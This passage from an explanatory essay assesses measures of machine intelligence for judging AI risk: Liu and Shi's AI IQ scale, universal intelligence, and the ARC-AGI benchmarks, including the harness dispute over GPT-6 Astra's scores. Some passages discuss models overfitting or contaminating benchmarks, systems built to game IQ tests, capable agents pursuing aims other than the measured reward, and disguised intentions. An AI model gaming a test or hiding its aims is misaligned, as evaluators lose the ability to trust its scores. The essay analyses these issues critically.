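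They first needed a description that fitted both. They started with the von Neumann architecture, the standard plan of a computer, which has a calculator, a control unit, a memory, an input and an output. To this they added a part that generates new knowledge and a store of knowledge that many systems share, such as the internet. In the resulting model, an intelligent system acquires knowledge from outside, masters it, creates more and passes it on.

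Liu and Shi (2015), in *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*, describe how they turned the four abilities into 15 sub-tests. Twenty psychologists set the weights by the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately and revise them after seeing what the others think. A sub-test has a maximum of 100 marks, in most cases 25 for each of four questions. A search engine earned the marks only if the first result it returned, within three minutes, contained the right answer. The total is

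$$IQ_A = \sum_{i=1}^{15} F_i W_i$$

where $F_i$ is the mark on sub-test $i$ and $W_i$ its weight. Liu and Shi call this total the absolute IQ, which is a confusing name for a percentage. On an ordinary IQ test, 97 is slightly below the average for a person's age. Here it means 97 of 100 available points.

In 2014 they gave the test to 50 search engines from 25 countries and regions and to people aged 6, 12 and 18. Multiplying the published sub-test marks by the weights shows where the points came from:

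| Ability | Sub-tests | Available | Google | Age 6 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Recognising text, sound, images | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Master | General knowledge, translation, calculation | 15 | 13.5 | 3 | 12 |
| Create | Ordering, association, storytelling, speculation, selection, finding rules | 65 | 0 | 32.5 | 65 |
| Output | Answering in text, sound, images | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
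| Total | | 100 | 26.5 | 55.5 | 97 |

Google scored highest of the search engines, ahead of the Chinese engine Baidu, which scored 23.5. Nineteen engines scored 6, all of it for accepting a typed sum such as "1+1=?" and answering it in text. Liu and Shi concluded that even Google had less than half the intelligence of a six-year-old. They also found that machines were catching up with people or overtaking them in knowledge and calculation, but scored nothing for creation.

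The pattern of scores is more informative than the total, because the total depends so heavily on the weights. Every search engine scored zero on creation, which was worth 65 points, so none could have scored above 35 overall. If the psychologists had given mastery and creation 40 points each, Google would have scored 49 and the six-year-olds 48, with no change in any answer. The children would still lead by 67.5 to 55 if all four abilities counted equally, and the 18-year-olds would stay ahead under any weights that gave creation a reasonable share. But Liu and Shi's headline comparison was between Google and a child, and its result depends on the choice of weights, which no experiment can check.

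### What the questions tested

Liu and Shi's mathematical model uses a strict definition of creation, in which a system must produce knowledge that was neither in its own memory nor in the store that all systems share. Their test questions, however, require only common sense and simple reasoning. One task is to pick the odd one out among a snake, a tree, a tiger, a dog and a rabbit. Another is to say what the weather is like if most people in the street have umbrellas and the ground is wet, and a third is to put some numbers in order of size. Because the examiner already has the correct answers, these questions can't test whether a system produces knowledge that nobody has yet.

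Four of the questions require writing a new story from given words such as "sky", "rainbow", "panda", "mountain" and "hunter". No search engine could do this in 2014, but ChatGPT could do it in seconds eight years later, so what had looked like the widest gap on this scale closed quickly. Liu and Shi had expected machines to advance slowly in creation, and imagined a future where machines did the low-level intellectual work and people did the high-level work.

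Search engines were also an odd choice if the aim was to learn whether AI threatens people, because they were not designed to tell stories and the warnings were about future systems. Watson, the IBM computer that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, was on the list for later testing.

The human scores are even less certain. Liu and Shi write of "three human subjects" in their December 2015 paper, but their April paper reports 150 people, 50 at each age. The marks look like those of three individuals. On the nine sub-tests with four questions, all 27 human marks are 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. One person answering four questions must get one of these marks, but an average over 50 people rarely would. The marks might be medians, though neither paper describes them that way. If the 55.5 comes from a single child, a different six-year-old could easily have scored differently, since each question in the five most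 heavily weighted creation sub-tests is worth 3 points of the total.

### The deviation formula

Liu and Shi also converted the absolute scores into what they call deviation IQs. A human IQ states how far a person is from the average of others of the same age, with the average set at 100 and each standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, worth 15 points:

$$IQ = 100 + 15 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

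Their formula leaves out the 15, so one standard deviation is worth a single point and nearly everyone ends up close to 100. The 53 absolute scores in their 2014 table have a mean of 15.41 and a standard deviation of 17.02. For Google, the formula then gives

$$100 + \frac{26.5 - 15.41}{17.02} \approx 100.65$$

but the table prints 102.13. In the table below, the last two columns are a recalculation from the absolute scores and do not appear in Liu and Shi's paper.

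| Test-taker | Absolute | Deviation IQ as printed | Recalculated | With the factor of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18 | 97 | 104.85 | 104.79 | 172 |
| Age 12 | 84.5 | 104.11 | 104.06 | 161 |
| Age 6 | 55.5 | 102.39 | 102.36 | 135 |
| Google | 26.5 | 102.13 | 100.65 | 110 |
| Baidu | 23.5 | 101.69 | 100.48 | 107 |
| Weakest engines | 6 | 99.46 | 99.45 | 92 |

The recalculated and printed figures agree to within a tenth of a point for the humans and the weakest engines, so the recalculation uses the right formula. Google's printed figure is about 1.5 points too high, which matters because the entire table covers little more than five points. The printed table puts Google almost level with the six-year-olds, although it had fewer than half their marks. The printed figures for three Chinese engines, Baidu, So and Sogou, are also more than a point too high. The absolute scores of all four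 engines are consistent with their sub-test marks, so the errors probably arose in the conversion.

Restoring the factor of 15 would not fix the deviation IQs. An 18-year-old would have an IQ of 172 simply because 50 of the 53 entries in the comparison group are search engines. Deviation scores also can't show progress by the group as a whole. Halving every absolute score in the table would halve the mean and the standard deviation too, so every deviation IQ would stay the same. Liu and Shi wanted to track AI from year to year. Absolute scores are better for that, and their next ranking gave only absolute scores.

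### Seven grades and two curves

*Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) gives the 2016 results. Google's score had risen from 26.5 to 47.28 and Baidu's from 23.5 to 32.92. Microsoft's search engine Bing scored 31.98 and Apple's assistant Siri 23.94. The human scores were still those from 2014, so Google was about eight points behind the six-year-olds.

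A change in the test may explain part of the rise. Under the 2014 rules, every question is worth a multiple of a quarter point, so a total of 47.28 is impossible. The team must have altered the questions, weights or marking, or averaged several attempts. They describe the 2016 work as still in progress.

The same paper sorts all systems into seven grades, according to whether they exchange information with people, can add to their knowledge, share it with other systems and create more:

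| Grade | What the system can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take information in or give it out, but not both | None in reality |
| 1 | Neither, as far as a human tester can see | Stones |
| 2 | Both, with a fixed store of knowledge | Smart refrigerators |
| 3 | Expand its knowledge, without a network | Home computers, phones |
| 4 | Share knowledge through a network | Google Brain, many websites |
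| 5 | Create knowledge | People |
| 6 | All of this without limit | A god |

Liu and colleagues put AlphaGo in the third grade. The program, from Google's DeepMind, had just beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. It missed the fourth grade because Google had not let it play online, and the fifth because, in their view, it followed rules set by people and could not create. They argue that novelty alone is not creativity, since a program that multiplies random pairs of numbers 361 times will also produce a sequence nobody has seen before.

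Liu and colleagues are right about novelty, but AlphaGo's new sequences won games against an expert, while a random list of products is useless. Feldman (2017), in *Study Ranks Google as Most Intelligent AI*, also objects that human players, too, learn from other people and choose moves in response to their opponents. Liu and colleagues wrote that they would be more willing to credit AlphaGo with innovation if it could gain experience from simulated games without human help. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned the game entirely by playing against itself.

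The grades are of little use for judging danger. AlphaGo ranks below an ordinary website because a website shares information through a network. A network connection could increase risk by letting a system reach more targets, but the grade does not reflect what the system can do once connected.

Liu and colleagues drew human intelligence as a slowly rising line and AI as one of two possible curves. The first curve rises quickly and crosses the human line, while the second approaches it without ever crossing. Yearly tests of the best systems were supposed to show which curve AI was on.

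Two years of data could not show when Google would reach the 18-year-olds' score of 97. If Google had continued to gain 10.4 points a year, it would have taken nearly five years. If its score had kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would have taken about two and a half. If its progress had slowed as it got closer, it might never have reached 97. Feldman also says that more data points are needed.

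More data would not have been enough, because the scale stops at 100 and the 18-year-olds are already at 97. A system's score has to level off as it nears 100, so even an AI far beyond any human would produce a curve much like the second one. Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. A test meant to detect machines overtaking people needs plenty of questions that people can't answer.

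### From the score to the threat

Liu and Shi never say what a score of 150 would mean for human safety, if their scale had no ceiling and an AI system could reach it. The scale has no threshold above which a system counts as dangerous, and no study links higher scores to more harm. A computer worm could shut down hospitals and still score zero, because it can't answer questions such as "1+1=?".

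*Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) later revised the scale, adding abilities more relevant to AI as a threat, such as telling enemies from friends, changing the physical world and disguising true intentions. The ability to disguise intentions would matter a great deal for safety, although its one-line description seems to be about detecting disguised intentions rather than disguising one's own. The column for the weights is empty, so nobody could calculate a score from the published scale.

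That paper also splits AI IQ into three. The general IQ is meant to show whether AI can surpass people, the service IQ rates a product's usefulness to people, and the value IQ is the service IQ divided by the price. The service IQ includes obeying the law, behaving ethically and protecting people in hazardous situations. The split is sensible in one respect, because it separates what an AI can do from what it tends to do. But it also means that the general IQ, which is meant to address the worry about machines overtaking people, doesn't measure whether they would harm anyone.

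Liu and Shi were right to propose giving people and machines the same test every year, with the rival predictions written down beforehand. This was more than Musk or Ng had offered. Liu and Shi also published the questions and the mark on every sub-test, which others would need to check their arithmetic.

### Human IQ tests given to machines

A simpler approach is to give machines the IQ tests that people take. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first such test in France in 1905 to identify children who needed extra help at school. IQ tests have lasted because people who do well on the puzzles also tend to do well at school and in other kinds of mental work.

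A machine can solve IQ test puzzles without having other abilities. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe, of Monash University in Australia, described a program of fewer than a thousand lines that scored around the human average on several published IQ tests. It had routines for common types of question, such as completing a series of numbers, and could do nothing else. Chen (2026) notes in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that later researchers have also built AI systems specifically for IQ puzzles. A developer who wants a high score can train a system on each type of question separately, without improving its abilities outside the test.

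Language models are far more general than that program, but their training data includes a large part of the public internet, where many IQ puzzles are posted with their solutions. Chen imagines two AI agents, only one of which was trained on material related to the test. That agent may get the higher IQ even if the other is better at everything else. Because the training data is so vast, outsiders can rarely tell whether a model has been trained on such material.

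People publish IQ scores for language models anyway. The website Tracking AI, for example, gives chatbots a puzzle test from Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, and lists the results as IQs. It also uses a second test whose questions have not been published online. If a model does much better on the public test than on a private one of similar difficulty, some of its score probably comes from familiarity with the questions. Chen accepts that newer models tend to score higher, but he argues that this could reflect more training data related to the tests as well as more ability.

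Even a score free of this problem would be hard to interpret. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the human average, so a machine with that score answered as many questions correctly as a person at that level. A person's score is also evidence of many abilities that the test doesn't measure, because researchers have studied how those abilities correlate in people. They may not correlate in the same way in machines. The score also depends on when the publisher last adjusted the test to the population. Average human performance rose by between 5 and 25 points per generation, a trend named after the political scientist James Flynn, so the same answers earn a lower IQ on a recently adjusted test.

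Chen proposes a condition for any such measure. If one system beats another on the test, it should also be likely to do better in similar real-world situations, other things being equal. He doubts that IQ tests meet this condition for AI, and prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. Researchers could check his doubt about IQ tests by ranking models by IQ and by performance on real work, then comparing the two rankings. To judge how dangerous the models are, they would have to include dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended network, because a test that predicts success at accountancy may still predict success at hacking poorly.

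## Universal intelligence, a mathematical definition

The Turing test and Liu and Shi's scale both measure intelligence by comparison with people. The computer scientists Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply equally to a person, a fly and a machine far more intelligent than either. After surveying some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, they defined intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

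### From a phrase to a formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing keys. The environment is whatever responds to each action, sending back an observation and a reward, a number for how well the agent is doing. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter use rewards because not every agent understands instructions, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick.

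One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which comes up half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. They think almost any problem fits this framework, though for many problems, such as writing a good novel, someone would first have to work out how to calculate the reward.

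Legg and Hutter's "wide range" includes every environment that a computer could simulate, even those that involve chance, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best one to try first. Intelligence tests rely on this principle too. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers for $k = 1$ to $4$, and gives 58 as the fifth.

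They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A random string of the same length almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Even a hugely complex environment can be easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

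Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the set of environments, $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of environment $\mu$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there.

Suppose that only three environments exist and that two agents earn the following rewards in them:

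| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Third | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.1 | 1 |

$$\Upsilon(A) = \frac{0.9}{4} + \frac{0.1}{16} + \frac{0.1}{64} \approx 0.233$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = \frac{0.5}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.203$$

Agent A is more intelligent by this measure, even though B is perfect in two of the three environments, because the simplest environment has 16 times the weight of the most complex one.

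Specialized agents score badly across the full set of environments. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because the basic program learns a little in almost every environment and Deep Blue can only play chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

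### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on its programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the program for a chess environment would be very short. Legg and Hutter therefore have to measure complexity relative to a particular reference machine, an idealised computer with its own language.

Another machine might reverse the complexities in the table, so that the first environment takes 6 bits and the third takes 2. Agent B would then lead by about 0.320 to 0.045, though neither agent has changed.

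Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Any such machine can run another's programs through a translating program, so switching machines changes complexities by no more than the translator's length. A 20-bit change is negligible in a complexity of a million bits, but it can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter still expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

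Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that nothing guarantees this, because a suitable choice of machine can put AIXI close to the bottom of the scale. They look at which action AIXI takes first and describe an environment in which that action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. They then choose the weights so that this environment counts for, say, 99.9% of the total. AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

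They also proved the reverse, that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, comes as close as you like to the top score on some machine. The proof uses an environment that gives zero reward forever after any departure from the chosen behaviour. If AIXI initially assigns a high enough probability to this environment, it will conform as long as conforming earns even a little reward, and will never find out whether departing would have been punished. This problem does not arise for pure prediction, where a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because a forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

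These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. The physicist Markus Müller had earlier tried and failed to single out the simplest machines mathematically. Allowing only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine still requires choosing the standard.

Critics of the 2007 definition had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which, roughly, no method beats any other when all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter correctly replied that their formula does not count problems equally, but this also means that agents' scores depend heavily on the weights. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because without it no agent would be more intelligent than another. That partly defends the definition, but the choice of a particular weighting still needs to be justified.

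*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to the preference for simplicity itself. It claims that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those of 100 bits or less determine the score almost completely. The figure of 100 can't hold for every reference machine, since one of Leike and Hutter's machines has no short programs. Each extra bit also halves the weight of a single environment, but there can be up to twice as many programs of the next length, which can offset the halving. Still, any particular complicated environment counts for almost nothing. If describing a bank's computer network takes 1,000 bits more than describing the coin game, the network's weight is smaller by a factor of $2^{1000}$, and skill at breaking into it adds practically nothing to the score.

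### Why nobody can compute the score

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, even once a machine has been chosen. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so confirming it means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run for a very long time and others never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs eventually stop. Finding a short program that produces the environment therefore shows only that the complexity is no higher than that program's length. The score also depends on infinitely many environments.

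Legg and Hutter do not think this ruins the definition. They compare it to the mathematical definition of randomness as the absence of any pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so practical tests look for many of them. If one of those tests became the definition, someone could design a non-random sequence that passed it. Keeping the definition separate from the tests makes sense for intelligence too, because developers can easily train a system for a known test. But people who want to know whether a real machine is dangerous still need a test.

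### Tests based on the definition

One way around the problem is to count a program's running time as part of its complexity, which makes the complexity computable. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, had already done this in the 1990s in a test of letter sequences. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 on the test's scale and continues with m, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. People who took the test got plausible results. But the test covers only the ability to spot patterns and doesn't require the test-taker to act or explore.

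In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) then proposed a test that does involve acting in environments. They called it an anytime test because, as the technology news site New Atlas explained, an examiner can interrupt it at any moment, and more time gives a more accurate score. They intended it for people, animals and machines of any speed or level of intelligence.

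In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave people and a program a simplified test of this kind, in environments with three to nine states. The program used Q-learning, a 1989 method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Legg and Veness report in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that people did no better than the program. They suspect that the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. Legg and Hutter had also wondered in 2007 whether people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, would score much higher than some learning programs. The Q-learning program posed no threat to anybody, so a machine can match people on a test derived from this definition long before it can do anything that Bostrom worries about.

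Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. They generated environments by writing random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. Short programs come up more often in such a sample, so no separate weighting is needed. Because some programs never stop, they discarded any that ran for more than 1,000 steps between two actions. They also ran each program twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero. The agent's average reward is its "algorithmic intelligence quotient", or AIQ.

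In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

1. An agent that acts at random.
2. An agent that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores everything else it observes.
3. Three versions of Q-learning, with the more sophisticated versions ahead.
4. MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI.

This is the order Legg and Veness expected. But MC-AIXI learns slowly and did worse against the other agents in shorter trials, so the ranking depends on how long the trials are. Giving MC-AIXI more computation for planning consistently raised its score.

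The experiment also gives some evidence about how much the choice of reference machine matters. Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, and swapped the order in which it delivered observations and rewards. The results stayed much the same. This is mildly encouraging, but these machines are all variants of one tiny language, and Legg and Veness count them as a single data point. A language built around physical space or human conversation might rank agents quite differently. There is also little to check the scores against. Better-designed agents score higher, which shows that the test behaves sensibly at the low end, among programs whose ranking was already clear.

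### What the definition offers the debate about risk

The definition gives a meaning to "more intelligent than humans" that does not depend on human exams. Once somebody has chosen a reference machine, people and machines can be scored on the same scale, and a machine surpasses people if its score is higher. Unlike Liu and Shi's scale, this one extends well above the human level. The definition treats intelligence much as Bostrom does, as skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. The score does not depend on how a machine works inside, so a program that looked up its answers in a gigantic precomputed table would count as intelligent if it performed well. That seems right for judging danger, because using a table would not make a machine that can outmanoeuvre people any safer.

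Nineteen years later, Legg and Hutter returned to the measure in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). They and their coauthors use it to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum extending far beyond people, but they say they do not mean the score literally. Their concrete threshold for superintelligence is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. This threshold is easier to picture than a value of $\Upsilon$, but no one could run the comparison.

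They also explain why one can't look up where a current chatbot falls on the scale. AIXI is a method of learning that starts with no experience, while a chatbot is the product of training on an enormous amount of text. A fair test would either compare AIXI with the whole training method or give AIXI the same text first. The chatbot might even do better on a particular set of tasks, since AIXI has the advantage only as the range of tasks becomes very broad.

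A low score would not guarantee safety either. Leike and Hutter point out that the lowest possible score belongs to an agent they call AIXI's twin sister, which uses all of AIXI's skill to get as little reward as possible. The formula measures capability only if the agent is trying to get the reward, so a very capable machine with other aims could score low.

The original theory is also a poor tool for studying how a machine would respond if people tried to switch it off or rewrite it. AIXI considers only computable environments, and because AIXI itself can't be computed, it can't represent itself as part of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and share it with other agents like themselves, but it does not produce a score for any existing system.

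Genewein and colleagues consider the more modest change of limiting the environments to tasks of present or future human interest. With a strict limit, AIXI would lose many of its mathematical guarantees, and somebody would have to decide which tasks to include, but the score would be more relevant to the world people live in. Designers of practical tests, including François Chollet, have to choose tasks anyway. Chollet's rival definition equates intelligence with how efficiently a system learns new tasks.

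## ARC-AGI, a test of learning new tasks

AI researchers often compare machines with people by how well each plays a board or video game. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected that this measures skill, which developers can raise as much as they like by building knowledge of the game into the system or giving it more practice. If one person types 60 words a minute after 20 hours of practice and another needs 2,000 hours to reach that speed, a typing test gives both the same score, although the first is clearly the better learner.

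Chollet, who worked at Google at the time, therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula for a system that reaches some required level of skill is

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the information about the task that the system starts with, experience is the information it receives while learning, and generalisation difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond its training. Chollet measures all three by program length, much as Legg and Hutter measure complexity, so nobody can compute this score exactly either.

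The program with the gigantic table of answers can count as intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition, but not under Chollet's, because its skill came from whoever built the table. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, takes a middle position. One speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

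Skill gained through extensive practice also matters when judging how dangerous a program is. A program that has practised on a million break-ins may rob a bank as well as one that worked out the method itself. Efficient learning matters more when nobody could have practised beforehand, for example because the bank has just replaced its security system.

### One puzzle, step by step

Chollet's practical test was a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns one into the other. One of the published puzzles goes like this:

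1. The first "before" grid has green squares on a black background, and some of them form a ring. The "after" grid is the same except that the black squares inside the ring are now yellow.
2. Perhaps black squares turn yellow when they are next to green ones, or perhaps only when green surrounds them.
3. Other pairs contain green lines that don't close. The black squares beside these lines stay black, so being next to green is not enough.
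4. In some rings the green squares touch only at their corners. The inside turns yellow anyway, so such a ring counts as closed.
5. The test-taker gets a new "before" grid with different shapes and has to produce the whole "after" grid. One wrong square makes the answer wrong.

Solving an ARC task requires only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and the difference between inside and outside, and no words or facts. Chollet chose this knowledge to be as close as possible to what people are born with. Since everyone also sees the same few examples, the test is meant to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly equal, so that differences in scores reflect differences in learning.

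### The first two versions

ARC-AGI-1 was hard for programs that rely on memory, because every puzzle has its own rule and Chollet kept some puzzles private for scoring. In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next four years, companies scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, yet the best score rose only to about 34%, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-2*.

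Two new methods ended the standstill in 2024. Competition teams trained a network further on each puzzle's examples before it answered, which brought the winning score to 53.5%. That December, Chollet reported that OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, had scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but its puzzles combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. People need about 300 seconds to solve a puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. Each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 0% for language models without a reasoning stage and single-digit percentages for public reasoning systems.

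The best scores then rose from about 3% in spring 2025 to above 90% in 2026. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% and a system from the company Poetiq, which had a model refine its own answers, at 54%.

Some of this rise may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from a better ability to learn new tasks. In the foundation's paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Chollet and his colleagues write that they believe the leading models overfitted the first two, meaning that training had prepared them specifically for this kind of puzzle. Keeping test puzzles private protects against memorised answers, but a developer can still have a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. As evidence, the paper cites the working of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model had received grids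 of plain numbers, with no mention of ARC, but wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers.

That is good evidence that the model had met ARC material in training, as would be expected with a famous public benchmark. It doesn't show that Google set out to train for the test, or how much the familiarity raised the model's score. *PotARCin* (2026) raises a related doubt about ARC-AGI-1, on which the best models now score close to the maximum. It questions whether a model that draws the right grid has learned the rule well enough to reuse it in closely related puzzles.

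### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To make it harder to train for the test, ARC Prize published only 25 of the games and made the private ones different from them.

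The score depends on how many moves a player needs. For a level that a typical successful person finishes in $h$ moves and the AI in $a$ moves, *VISTA* (2026) gives the official scorer's formula as

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An AI that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. (The *ARC-AGI-3* paper prints the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but its text also gives 115% as the maximum.) Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels and an AI finishes the first at human speed, needs twice as many moves for the second and third, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

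$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.25}{1+2+3+4+5} = 15\%$$

When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize left out games that fewer people finished. The human baseline for each level comes only from people who completed that level. Someone who got stuck in half the games would score far below 100%, so the human standard is higher than what one ordinary person would achieve.

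The formula also counts only moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking doesn't count toward the score, so a model can rehearse a thousand sequences internally before it makes a move. The formula doesn't count anything the model learned before the game began, either. Chollet's definition divides by priors as well as experience, but the test measures only experience within the game and relies on the games' novelty to control for the rest.

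At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the paper. A model could get about the same score by finishing only the introductory level, at human speed, in roughly one game out of ten. By summer, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, and on 3 September ARC Prize published a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Two scores on the same day

ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same games. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of how much the model reasons before it acts:

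| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

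The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It keeps only the notes a model writes down and discards the model's private reasoning between moves. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

The two headline figures come from different effort settings because each is the best in its column. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 percentage points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The article also corrects an error: many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's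 62.7%, which is still a large gain.

OpenAI had complained about the test conditions in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its conversation condensed. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra were consistent with its result.

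### Whose capability is it?

At first, ARC Prize came close to saying that a score can be credited to the model only if the model gets no help. In its March paper, it promised official scores without any harness, arguing that a future AGI would not need special help with new tasks.

The paper gives a good example of what it was meant to avoid. Researchers at Duke University built a harness with three of the public games in mind. In a version of another game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but in a different game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The harness seems to have contained strategies that happened to suit some games. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a more extreme case, a harness into which ARC Prize deliberately put as much human intelligence as it could. That harness scored 95.3% on the public games.

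The Provider Adapter is different because it retains the model's reasoning, which is useful for almost any long task and gives the model no information about these games. The people in ARC Prize's study could remember what they had just been thinking, so in this respect testing with the adapter is closer to the human conditions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization", but that doesn't match ARC Prize's description of the adapter as a way to manage memory.

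Capability refers to a system at its best, so 99.9% is the better estimate of Astra's capability on these games. The 62.7% figure is more useful for comparing Astra with rivals under equal conditions. Both scores are for a model combined with some software. For safety, the higher figure usually matters more, since a company or a criminal will use whatever set-up works best.

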